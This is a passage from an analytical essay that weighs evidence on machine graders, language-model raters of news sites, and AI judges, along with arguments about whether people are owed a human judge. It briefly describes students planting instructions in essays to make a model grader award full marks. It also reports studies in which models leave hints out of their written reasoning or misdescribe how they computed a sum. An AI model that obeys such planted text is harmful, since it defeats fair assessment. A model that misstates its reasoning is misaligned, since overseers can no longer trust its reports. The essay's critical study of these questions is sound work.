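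His most serious objection is that the study measured people and programs in different ways. It compared the two human readers with each other, but compared the programs with an official score derived from both readers' scores. In four sets, the official score was the higher of the two. Suppose an essay falls between a 3 and a 4, and the readers are equally likely to give 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. The readers agree half the time. The higher score is 4 in three of the four cases, so a program that always gives such essays a 4 matches the official score 75 per cent of the time and looks better than the readers. In one of these sets, the readers' kappa with each other was 0.74, while the typical program's kappa with the official score was 0.81.

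The study also reported no tests of statistical significance. Nine programs, nine sets of scores and five measures gave 405 results, and some would look impressive by chance. Shermis later told a reporter that the companies had agreed to take part only if he didn't run such tests. About a third of the programs' kappas were below 0.70, compared with one of the human readers' nine kappas.

Perelman concludes that the data, if anything, favour the human readers. His best evidence is a set of argumentative essays in which the first reader's score alone was the official one, so the second reader and the programs were both measured against that score. For ideas, organisation and style, the second reader agreed with it at a kappa of 0.80, and the programs at 0.62 to 0.74.

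Another set of longer essays gives a different result. There the official score was the sum of the two readers' scores, and the typical program's correlation with it was 0.80, while the readers' correlation with each other was 0.73. A sum of two scores is more reliable than either one and therefore easier to predict. If we correct for this, the typical program's correlation with a single reader is about 0.74, practically the same as the correlation between the two readers. Perelman notes that the readers in this set agreed exactly far more often than any program matched the official score, but this comparison is also unfair, because the readers had to agree on a six-point scale and the programs had to match a total with eleven possible values.

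In the Hewlett study, the programs were clearly worse than a second reader on one set of real essays and about as good on another, so the study doesn't establish whether machines grade as well as people.

### Language models as graders

The programs of 2012, like edX's software, had to be trained on scored answers to each question. A language model can mark an essay from written instructions alone. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies of this kind of grading from 2022 to August 2025 and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97, many below 0.70. Even within one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. Some researchers published only their best result, so the literature probably overstates how well the models agree with human graders. Most of the studies also used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old.

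Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested newer models on 761 real psychology assignments, including coursework and examination answers, from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark each assignment out of 100, without sample assignments to learn from. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model and tested it on the remaining assignments.

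An average of the three models gave the best kappa at each university, with 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester. All of these values are below the usual threshold. At Manchester, no model matched the human marker's degree class on more than 37 per cent of the assignments. A university that had read only the Cambridge results would have expected much closer agreement at Manchester. GPT-5.4 was the strongest single model at Cambridge but had the lowest kappa at Manchester.

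The models were at least consistent. When Corsi and colleagues had them mark 165 assignments five times each, the class of degree stayed the same for 87 to 99 per cent of assignments, depending on the model. But the models consistently avoided high and low marks. They marked assignments about 12 points higher than humans did when the human mark was below 50, and about 12 points lower when it was First-class (70 or more). When the human marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by less than three.

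Some of this compression would appear even if the models were perfect. An assignment with a very high mark is often a good one that also had a generous marker, so a second marker will tend to give it less. If two human markers' scores have a correlation of 0.6, assignments that one of them marked ten points apart would differ by about six points in their true marks. The models' marks differ by only three points, so most of the compression probably comes from the models.

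The researchers tried to correct the narrow spread of the machine marks by stretching them until they were as spread out as the human ones. For Claude, this raised kappa from 0.39 to 0.49, but the average error also rose slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.6, because stretching the marks magnifies mistakes. A company could therefore advertise a higher kappa even though its marks were further, on average, from the examiners'.

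The models also tended to err in the same direction. All three marks were too high or all three too low on 63 per cent of the assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Swapping one model for another would therefore change fairly little, and a second model would be a poor check on the first. At Manchester, the models agreed most with one another and least with the human markers.

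However, those shared errors could also reflect mistakes by the human markers. If a tired marker gave 52 to an essay worth 68 and all three models gave it about 65, the study would count three errors in the same direction, though the only mistake was the marker's. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the models' errors from the markers', because each assignment had only one agreed human mark. They also couldn't make the fair comparison, with a second human marking the same work. Older British studies found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model at Cambridge reached 0.67, within that range, while the best single models at the other two universities were slightly below the range.

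*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. How hard a question was for human scorers had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and some of the questions that people scored most easily were among the hardest for the models. A school therefore can't assume that a machine will reliably score the answers its teachers find simple. Hardy also reports that GPT models working from instructions alone did far worse than the 2012 baseline, so newer technology doesn't necessarily grade better than an old program that has learned from a few hundred scored answers to the question.

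### Essays written for the machine

Nearly everyone in these trials was writing for a human reader. A student who knows that a program will mark her essay has a reason to write for the program, and features that used to be signs of good writing may then stop being so. For example, if long essays get high marks because good writers have more to say, bad writers can learn to raise their marks by padding.

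In 2001, ETS tested e-rater by inviting writing specialists, linguists and programmers to submit essays designed to fool it. Zhang describes one that repeated several paragraphs 37 times and received the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest from the human readers. According to a summary in NCTE's *Position Statement on Machine Scoring* (2013), two readers were within a point of each other on 92 per cent of the essays, while e-rater and the readers were that close on 65 per cent. E-rater overrated more essays than it underrated. Those it underrated included essays with subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions.

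The contributors were trying to fool e-rater, so the 65 per cent figure doesn't show how it did with ordinary candidates. But the trial shows that good agreement on ordinary essays can fall once writers know what the program rewards. ETS fixed e-rater's handling of repeated paragraphs. Perelman later worked with students on a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and commercial grading software gave some of its essays high marks.

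The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), the US professional body for English teachers, argued in 2013 that software people can trick in this way sorts students by whether they know the tricks. Its members had an obvious interest in the matter, but ETS, which sells grading software, conceded much the same weakness. Zhang wrote that candidates might still gain marks with sophisticated words and long memorised passages. She added, fairly, that these tactics may also work on human readers. However, a human reader would notice by the third repetition, well before the thirty-seventh.

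A modern language model would probably detect it too, but is likely to have different weaknesses. Corsi and colleagues cite research showing that models used as judges are affected by an answer's length and may reward style over substance. In their own data, assignments with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, while sentence complexity had no detectable relation to the human marks. This correlation doesn't prove that a student could raise her mark by lengthening her sentences, but it does make that a reasonable first thing to try.

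Language models also have a weakness that Page's program couldn't have had. The model receives both the essay and the marking instructions as text, so a student can include a sentence telling the grader to award full marks. A human examiner wouldn't wonder whether she had to obey that sentence, but Hardy notes that people can manipulate models with such planted instructions.

### Bias between groups of writers

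A grader can agree well with human markers overall and still treat one group unfairly. Suppose 1,000 students take a test scored from 1 to 6, 100 of them are writing in a second language, and the human scores have a standard deviation of one point. A program gives the second-language writers one point less than the human score and everyone else the same score. Its kappa is about 0.95, and its average score is a tenth of a standard deviation below the human average. It would still meet all three of the thresholds from 2012.

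Finding such a bias requires comparing the machine's scores with the human scores separately for each group, as Zhang recommends. She lists freedom from the influence of stereotypes among the software's strengths, but warns that a program can inherit biases from the human scores it learns from. If markers have scored certain students harshly, a program that predicts the markers' scores well will do the same, and this will increase its measured agreement with them.

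Removing names from essays may not prevent bias in language models' scores. Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which machine scores varied with the writer's gender, race or first language, which models can sometimes infer from the text. In an example from Hardy, ChatGPT scored a third-grader's story twice, with prompts that differed only in calling the student "White" or "Black". The story got 1 out of 2 with the "White" prompt and 0 with the "Black" prompt, which also drew harsher comments about the same spelling mistakes.

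We can't learn how often this happens from one pair of answers, because a chatbot may give different scores to the same prompt anyway. But a program can mark the same essay repeatedly, so researchers could run the comparison thousands of times and measure the bias precisely, even if they don't yet know how to remove it.

NCTE was concerned more with what the programs measured than with prejudice. It argued that software which concentrates on grammar and spelling penalises non-native speakers disproportionately. Whether this is unfair depends on the test. An examiner in English composition may reasonably take off marks for grammar, but a psychology examiner testing whether a student understands memory has less reason to. The finding that the models' marks rose with sentence complexity is more worrying because the assignments were in psychology and the human markers seem to have ignored complexity.

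### Machine graders in use

Testing organisations have mostly used machines in ways that don't require them to be as good as people. Zhang describes how ETS used its e-rater program. For practice tests, e-rater was the only grader, because little depended on the score. The TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, combined e-rater's score with a human one. In the GRE, e-rater only checked the human reader's score. If the two scores were too far apart, another person read the essay, and the candidate's result came from human scores alone.

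The GRE arrangement depends on the program making different mistakes from the reader, which is the opposite of what a board needs when it replaces the reader with the program. Even a program that grades fairly poorly can be useful here, because a reader who has skipped a page will usually give a score far from the one it predicted.

In 2013 Zhang didn't think the technology was ready to be the only grader when the stakes were high. Texas has since relied on machine scoring more than ETS did. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state's education agency would use a program to score the written answers in its school tests, and that people would rescore about a quarter of them, including those the program scored with low confidence.

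That safeguard works only as well as the program can predict its own errors. Corsi and colleagues asked their three models to rate their confidence in each mark, and the ratings were uninformative. A program built for one state's tests may well do better, and the state could check by having people score a random sample of the answers the program had marked with high confidence.

University lecturers now often put essays straight into a general-purpose model to grade them, and Corsi and colleagues set out to test this practice. They advise each university to run its own trial and to repeat it whenever the model changes.

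### Human scores as a standard

The best results so far come from programs trained on many scored answers to the same question. In some trials, mostly with short answers, such programs have differed from human readers about as much as the readers differ from each other. This is the kind of equality edX claimed for its software. But a student could still get a different mark from the machine than from a person, and the machine could be wrong more often. For longer essays, the evidence is mixed. For university assignments that a language model marks from instructions alone, nobody has yet shown even that the model agrees with one examiner as closely as a second examiner would.

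All these comparisons treat the human score as correct. Zhang points out that testing organisations use human scores both to train the program and to measure its success. If neat phrasing impresses markers, a program that learns to reward it will agree with them better than one that doesn't. NCTE went further and argued that machines match human scorers only because testing agencies have trained the scorers to work like machines, for instance by telling them not to judge whether a student's facts are accurate. Agencies would want scorers to follow fixed rules even without computers, so that the scorers agree with one another. But NCTE is right that machines can come to match people either because the machines improve or because the people are given a simpler job.

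Some parts of a human score can be right or wrong, while others rest only on custom. Whether the student who wrote about the ghost in *Hamlet* limited her claim to one scene is a matter of fact. A marker who missed the sentence limiting it made a mistake, even if ten other markers missed it too. But no fact about the essay makes it worth 68 rather than 66. Examiners settle that by marking in roughly the same way as one another, though not very precisely. Corsi and colleagues cite a study in which experienced markers in a single department interpreted the same criteria differently.

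When convention sets the standard, departing from it is an error. British universities treat 70 as the start of First-class work, so a model that gives First-class essays 60 is using the scale incorrectly, not showing that the essays are worse than examiners thought. But measuring agreement can penalize a model for being right about a matter of fact. If the model picked up the student's sentence and the marker missed it, the model would lose points in every trial described here.

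The test by Calderon and colleagues has the same limit. They prove that when the ratings are numbers, the best possible judge by their test always gives the average of the human ratings. Like the average of Volokh's panel, this judge would keep any mistake that all the markers make, and a machine that was right where all of them were wrong would do worse on the test than this judge.

Someone who thinks that a machine grades better than people therefore needs evidence other than agreement. Zhang suggests checking whether scores correlate more closely with other measures of writing ability than with unrelated abilities such as mathematics. An exam board could also give senior examiners the 180 scripts, out of the thousand, on which the graders disagree, without telling them which result came from the machine. If the examiners agreed with the machine on 120 of them, the board would have good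 evidence that the machine was the better grader. The board would still not find the ten scripts that both graders had got wrong.

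## Whether equal verdicts can rest on different grounds

A grading trial measures how often two graders agree, but not what their marks depend on. E-rater and human readers could agree on ordinary essays but disagree completely on one that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times.

A verdict's *grounds* are the facts it depends on. If an essay on *Hamlet* would have lost marks without its point about Horatio, but not if it had been a page shorter, the marker's grounds include the point but not the length. Two judges can have the same grounds but use different methods. One accountant may add a column of figures from the top and another from the bottom, but both totals depend on every figure. A judge may also misstate her grounds, because she is lying or because she doesn't know what they are.

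If two judges agreed on every possible case, they would have the same grounds in this sense, even if one of them was Block's lookup table. But a trial covers only some cases. If the long essays in a trial are also the well-argued ones, a marker who rewards argument and a program that rewards length will agree on all of them. They will disagree once a student hands in a short, well-argued essay. A researcher can find the difference sooner by changing one fact about a case, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

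### Ratings of news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, looked for different grounds behind similar ratings of news sites. One of them, Walter Quattrociocchi, also co-wrote the list of seven claimed differences between people and language models. The team gave the homepage text of 2,286 English-language sites to six models: two versions of Meta's Llama (3.1 405B and 4 Maverick), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each model had to rate each site as reliable or unreliable, identify its political leaning and list keywords that explained the rating. The researchers did not define "reliable" for the models.

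The models' labels were similar to experts' ratings but not equal to them. The researchers compared the labels with the ratings of NewsGuard, whose staff assess sites by written standards, such as whether a site corrects its errors and says who owns it. The models flagged 85 to 97 per cent of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 916 of the sites. The models often matched more than 90 per cent of its high and low ratings, but they disagreed with one another about the sites it rated medium.

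Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that this happens because extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, not because the models favour a party. A model may therefore treat a sober conservative newspaper as if it were a conspiracy site. If so, the models' verdicts rest partly on political leaning or something closely related to it. A rater can do quite well on such grounds. If 160 of 200 right-leaning sites in a sample were unreliable, a rater who condemned all 200 would be right about 80 per cent of them but would misjudge all 40 reliable ones.

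The pattern could also have arisen without any political grounds. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 sites for each combination of leaning and reliability, which made the groups equal in size but not in difficulty. If the reliable right-leaning sites had only just met NewsGuard's standards while the reliable left-leaning ones had met them easily, a slightly stricter rater who ignored politics would also have rejected more right-leaning sites.

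The keywords are even weaker evidence. For unreliable sites, the models listed words such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy", which mostly repeat the verdict. They also labeled some words from the homepages as critical to their ratings, such as "local news" for reliable sites and "deep state" for unreliable ones. These homepage words may have influenced the ratings, but a model could equally have produced its rating first and then picked words to fit.

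A test in which the models saw only a site's web address is more revealing. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models evidently judged many of the sites by reputation. An experienced editor could also judge the *Financial Times* without seeing its homepage, and reputation is often a good ground. But it could mislead a model if somebody had recently bought a respected local paper and filled it with invented stories.

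### Stated criteria and the claim about mechanism

In the second half of the study, the researchers recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in checking sources. Each participant chose five of six criteria for judging a news site and ranked them. The participants then looked at six sites, read up to two articles on each, and said whether each site was reliable. A chain of programs running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. One program ranked the criteria, two fetched the pages, five rated the site on one criterion each, and the last gave the verdict.

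The participants and Gemini nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini regularly placed transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while the participants rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The verdicts differed too. On the 27 sites that both could rate, Gemini identified every unreliable one but also rejected many reliable ones. The participants matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance. Gemini mostly agreed with the participants about the sites they distrusted but rejected 77 per cent of those they trusted.

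Loru and colleagues conclude that language models work by associations between words and statistical regularities "rather than genuine contextual interpretation". The evidence supports only the more cautious claim in their abstract, that such associations could influence the ratings.

The study's main difficulty is that it compared the models' verdicts with one group of people and their criteria with another. The models' verdicts resembled those of NewsGuard's experts, but their criteria differed from those of untrained participants, who trusted many sites that Gemini rejected. So the study contains no two judges who reached the same verdicts by different criteria. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers care about who owns a site, which was also among Gemini's stated criteria. On this evidence, the models resembled experts in their stated criteria as well as in their verdicts.

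Loru and colleagues also interpret the same answer differently depending on who gave it. When people ranked accuracy first, they took this as a likely sign of reasoning about content, but they attributed the same ranking from Gemini to patterns learned in training. They may be right, but the rankings can't show it, and the human participants did no better than chance at spotting unreliable sites, however they reasoned. Both groups also ranked the criteria before they saw any site, and someone who says that accuracy matters most may still go by the typeface when she has a few minutes to look at a website.

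A better test would change the sites. Researchers could show the same homepage under a respected name and an unknown one, or swap conservative stories for liberal ones with equally good sourcing. If the rating changed with the politics and not with the sourcing, they would have good evidence that it rests on bad grounds. They could run the same test on NewsGuard's analysts.

### A war crimes appeal with the facts changed

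Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment varied the facts across four versions of the same appeal. GPT-4o responded to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had in an earlier experiment, while the 31 federal judges showed the opposite pattern.

To take a simplified example, a trial could easily miss the difference between a judge who follows only precedent and one who follows only her sympathies.

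| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judge who follows precedent | Judge who follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the defendant | sympathetic | overturns the conviction | overturns the conviction |
| the defendant | unsympathetic | overturns the conviction | upholds it |
| the prosecution | sympathetic | upholds the conviction | overturns it |
| the prosecution | unsympathetic | upholds the conviction | upholds it |

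Both judges overturn half the convictions. If they heard only cases like those in the first and last rows, they would never disagree, and an observer might conclude that they judged the same way.

Real judges are less extreme. In a lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner himself said the defendant's character influenced them at the margins. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent, because it split 31 judges across four versions, leaving only about eight for each.

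Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o behaved differently from the judges in this experiment because it followed the law more accurately, so the experiment is not a case of a machine equalling human judges. They leave open whether that made it a better judge, and say that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that have divided scholars for centuries. Formalists think a judge should apply the legal rules and nothing else. Legal realists reply that judges have always considered more than the rules, and many people think they should. A formalist would say that GPT-4o did better than the judges, but a critic could say that it did not account for something the judges were right to consider.

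Law students are unfit to be judges for many reasons, but their respect for precedent may not be one of them, so GPT-4o's resemblance to them does not necessarily count against it. Medical students might likewise follow hand-washing rules more strictly than senior surgeons do, and patients would have little reason to object.

Posner and Saran (2025) published a summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited. It takes the judges' side more firmly, arguing that because experienced judges often depart from strict formalism, such departures must be essential to judging. This doesn't follow, because experienced judges also give very different sentences for the same crime, and hardly anyone considers that essential. To defend the judges, someone would have to explain why this defendant's character should have affected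 his appeal.

### Later experiments on machine judges

In a second experiment, Posner and his collaborators asked human judges and AI models which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges gave inconsistent answers and made some factual and legal mistakes, while the models applied the governing rules without error. The experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, which can be unfair to judges. Some courts apply a rule, such as that the law of the place of the accident governs, while others apply a standard and ask which place has the closest connection to the dispute. A judge who gives an unexpected answer under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows.

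In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on short descriptions of cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice. People balanced the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

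In the first experiment, Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges, including asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. It kept dismissing sympathy as legally irrelevant. Claude wrote in its summary that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. But in Katz and Zamir's experiments, a different instruction made the models disregard legal rules altogether, and milder ones, such as a prompt to consider sympathy, made them somewhat less rigid. The models' formalism therefore seems to depend a good deal on their instructions. But unlike the people, these models couldn't weigh one ground against the other.

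That is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a judge with such a model, because many disputes call for some of both. A tenant who pays her rent a day late because the bank's computers failed has broken the lease. A judge might let her stay but be less lenient with a tenant who is late every month. A court would have to tell the model in advance how much allowance to make, so it would still be doing the hardest part of the judging.

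The most favourable result for machines comes from sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark, since nobody knows the correct sentence, and found that every model came closer to it than the judges did. The study suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges, but this test is fairly easy to pass when judges disagree. If three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years, the average is 5, and they miss it by 3, 1 and 4 years. A program that gives 6 years misses it by only 1.

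A verdict's closeness to the average is also weak evidence of its grounds. A program that had learned only the usual sentence for burglary would do well on ordinary burglaries, but it would give the same sentence to a man who broke into a house to escape a blizzard.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

The grounds for a verdict matter in cases outside the trial, as a program for pneumonia patients shows. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several programs to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recalled the project in a 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. One program produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

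Asthma patients in the records had died less often, so the program's predictions for them were right. But they had survived because doctors knew how dangerous pneumonia was for them and sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the program to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the intensive care that had made the predictions right.

The researchers discovered the problem because they could read the program's grounds and knew enough medicine to find them absurd. Testing it on a million more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. A neural network had made the most accurate predictions, but nobody could read what it had learned. It might have learned the same rule about asthma, and others no one had thought of, so the team decided against using it on patients and chose a simpler, less accurate method.

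Legal programs can have the same fault. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* describes models that link charges to irrelevant facts, and reports that Huang and Ouyang tried to correct this by generating altered versions of cases. If most of the burglars in a set of past cases had been unemployed, a program might treat unemployment as evidence of burglary. It would often agree with the courts, but it would be most likely to wrongly convict innocent people who were unemployed.

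People are also sometimes right for the wrong reasons. A judge swayed by hunger may happen to rule correctly, but we would be just as unwise to rely on her in the next case.

This is consistent with the view that only output matters, because we are still judging the machine by the verdicts it would give, including those it hasn't yet given. But it undermines Volokh's advice to consider the output and not the method. A test can't include cases nobody has thought of, so even someone who cares only about future verdicts has good reason to look inside the machine.

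Volokh's requirement of written reasons protects patients only if the program's stated reasons are its real ones. If they are, his expert panel could catch the mistake about asthma, since no panel of doctors would accept asthma as a reason to call a patient safe.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Volokh requires an AI judge to give reasons that support its result, but they need not be what produced it. He says a true account of how a neural network decided might be a series of calculations that would mean nothing to us. He thinks human judges' explanations are often not the true ones either. He adds that most judges decline to answer questions about why they decided a case as they did, so a judge could hide her real motives just by saying little off the bench. In his opinion, an AI judge has no real views to hide and can be neither sincere nor insincere.

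This may be acceptable for a program whose grounds we already trust, but it makes the panel much less useful for discovering bad grounds. Suppose the pneumonia program wrote the most persuasive explanation it could for sending an asthma patient home. It would mention her age and steady pulse but leave out her asthma. The doctors might well be persuaded and approve a dangerous decision.

Volokh is right that people often misreport their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in 1977 in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when an interviewer suggested it. Position may have affected them only indirectly,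 if they looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse. But they still gave reasons, such as better knit, that couldn't have distinguished identical stockings.

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive and then, by sleight of hand, gave them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

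Choosing stockings is trivial, whereas a judge has more time, legal training and a duty to write down her reasons. Having to write them may affect what she decides. Judges say that an opinion sometimes "won't write", meaning that they try to justify a ruling, find that they can't and change their minds. Katz and Zamir's results fit this, because asking for reasons changed people's decisions more than the models'. So a judge's reasons may be partly an excuse for her decision and partly a constraint on it.

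For a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic tested language models much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested shoppers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in the reasoning it wrote before answering. On average, it appeared 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

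These figures are low, but the shoppers never mentioned position at all. The two tasks are too different to compare how honest people and models are about their reasons. The results do show that both can give reasons that differ from their real ones. They also suggest that a court should not treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it decided, and Posner gave the same warning in his lecture.

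The result may depend on how hard the task is. A model can take a professor's word without writing anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind, also in 2025, made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to calculate in several steps to get the answer. The models then usually wrote those steps out, because they needed to. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a complicated decision than to a simple one, though judging whether to believe a witness may take very few steps.

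Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its own account of them. In another 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another computed that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

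That explanation was false, and the method was unlike ours, but the answer depended on the digits of the two numbers, as it should. The pneumonia program also gave correct answers, but one of its grounds was a fact that should have counted toward the opposite answer. A bad ground gives us reason to distrust a machine's verdicts even if they have all been right so far, but a strange method doesn't necessarily.

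When judges misstate their grounds, machines that learn from their opinions are likely to learn the wrong ones. Posner calls this the "paradox of the official story". A judge who was lenient because she felt sorry for the defendant will seldom write that in her opinion, so the thousands of opinions a model learns from mostly cite precedent as the reason. This could be why GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which is what judges say they do but not what the judges in the experiment did.

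## Whether a person is owed a human judge

Suppose a machine judge reaches the right verdict on good grounds, and court officials answer for its mistakes. Some critics think the person judged has still lost something, because no human decided her case. This claim is stronger than a preference for human judges. If a court *owes* her a human judge, it wrongs her by giving her a machine, even when the machine rules exactly as a good human judge would.

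### A correct ruling on a fine

In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) divides the problems of machine-made law into easy and hard ones. He calls bias and secrecy "easy" because we can at least imagine a solution, such as an audit. The hard problem is whether even a perfect ruling or statute could have the authority of law if a machine wrote it. Avery leaves the question open but takes seriously the possibility that it couldn't.

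He contrasts law with surgery and algorithmic trading. If a robot removes an appendix as well as a surgeon does, the patient needs nothing more from the operation. Law may be different because its authority may depend on people deliberating, which includes arguing and giving one another reasons.

Avery describes a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court and explains why she thinks it was a mistake. A machine processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and returns a correct written decision. Avery argues that by offering her a hearing, the court also promised that someone would listen to her, interpret her arguments and explain how they had affected the decision, and that a person would take responsibility for the reasons.

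A better machine could keep part of this promise. Suppose the woman says she parked in a residents' bay because a branch hid the sign. A decision that read only "fine upheld" would not address her argument. But the machine could write that the council's photograph, taken that morning, shows the sign clearly. She would then know why her argument failed, and an official could take responsibility for the ruling, but no person would have listened to her.

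Avery draws here on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's 2019 article *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*. In Avery's account, Pasquale sees law as a system in which people are accountable to one another. Due process therefore requires someone to hear the party and respond to her arguments in good faith, as well as follow the correct steps. Pasquale accepts that automation may reduce errors, but he fears that it will weaken the law's legitimacy and the public's trust in it.

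If being heard by a person matters in itself, people lose something when a machine decides, even if it decides in their favor. Similarly, a poet might win a prize and then learn that the jury drew her name from a hat. She keeps the money, and she may even have been the best poet, but she wanted the jury to read her poems. A driver whose fine is canceled by a machine is unlikely to complain, because she probably just wanted her money back. A man accused of theft by his employer may be more like the poet, because he wants somebody to look at the evidence and conclude that he is honest.

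### Changing places with the judge

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be subject to judgment themselves. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a man of fraud lives under the same law and could one day be tried under it. This makes the verdict a form of self-rule, in which citizens apply to one another a law that binds them all. This defense of human judges doesn't rely on the value of being heard. Nor does it rely on the common argument that humans catch errors machines miss, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect to weaken as machines improve.

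In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment", Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, whoever judges others should also be liable to be judged. Their main example is the criminal jury, although they don't claim that juries came about for this reason. On their view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

It is unclear how realistic the possibility of changing places has to be. If a judge only has to be subject to the law, a judge who owns three houses qualifies to hear eviction cases. But she will never fall behind with her rent, so being subject to the law may do little to make her think "there but for the grace of God". If she must have a realistic chance of changing places, the principle disqualifies many human judges, including any adult who judges children, since adults will never be children again.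 Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that equality matters, not what the judge feels. The judge with three houses is still subject to the law, while a machine that no court can punish is not.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, answers that role-reversibility is a means to other goals, which AI judges might achieve without it. When two children share a cake, it makes sense to let one cut and the other choose, because the cutter then has a reason to be fair. A machine that always cuts equal slices doesn't need that reason. Likewise, we may want human judges to live under the law they apply because people tend to abuse power, and a machine with nothing to gain might not need this safeguard.

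This reply is weaker if the aim is self-rule, since even a perfectly fair machine isn't a citizen. But citizens who voted to install the machine, and could vote to remove it, would arguably still rule themselves, as they already do mostly through officials they have never met.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, later linked the idea to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A program can take a year off a sentence. Perhaps this is mercy only if the judge can imagine being in the defendant's place, but the defendant is released a year early either way.

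Mercy is also an awkward basis for a right, because we usually think of it as something a court may give but doesn't owe. A defendant might still be owed a judge who is *able* to show mercy. But that judge might show mercy to others and not to him, and this risk is considerable, since judges' sentences for the same crime can differ by years.

### Authorised procedure and crowded courts

Legal positivists think that a ruling is law if it was made in the way the legal system recognises. On this view, if a constitution authorised a machine to decide parking cases, its rulings would be as much law as any judge's. Origin matters in the same way for banknotes. A perfect forgery isn't money because the central bank didn't authorise it, but genuine notes are money even though a machine printed them.

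Avery considers this objection in a footnote and replies that it concerns only whether a ruling is valid, while he is interested in the practices through which law gains legitimacy in the eyes of the people it governs. The distinction is fair, since a valid ruling can come from a court that nobody should respect. But if he accepts that the machine's ruling would be valid, the driver can't refuse to pay on the ground that it isn't law. She has to argue that the law has treated her badly, which requires saying what it owed her.

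The hearing Avery describes is also better than many people get. Suppose a traffic court has 120 cases in a three-hour morning, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The judge has already heard about two hidden signs that morning and may make up his mind before the driver finishes her first sentence. The critics can reply that the court should hire more judges, and that people can be owed a good hearing even when they get a bad one. This is true, but until the court finds the money, the driver's choice is between a machine and a 90-second hearing with a judge.

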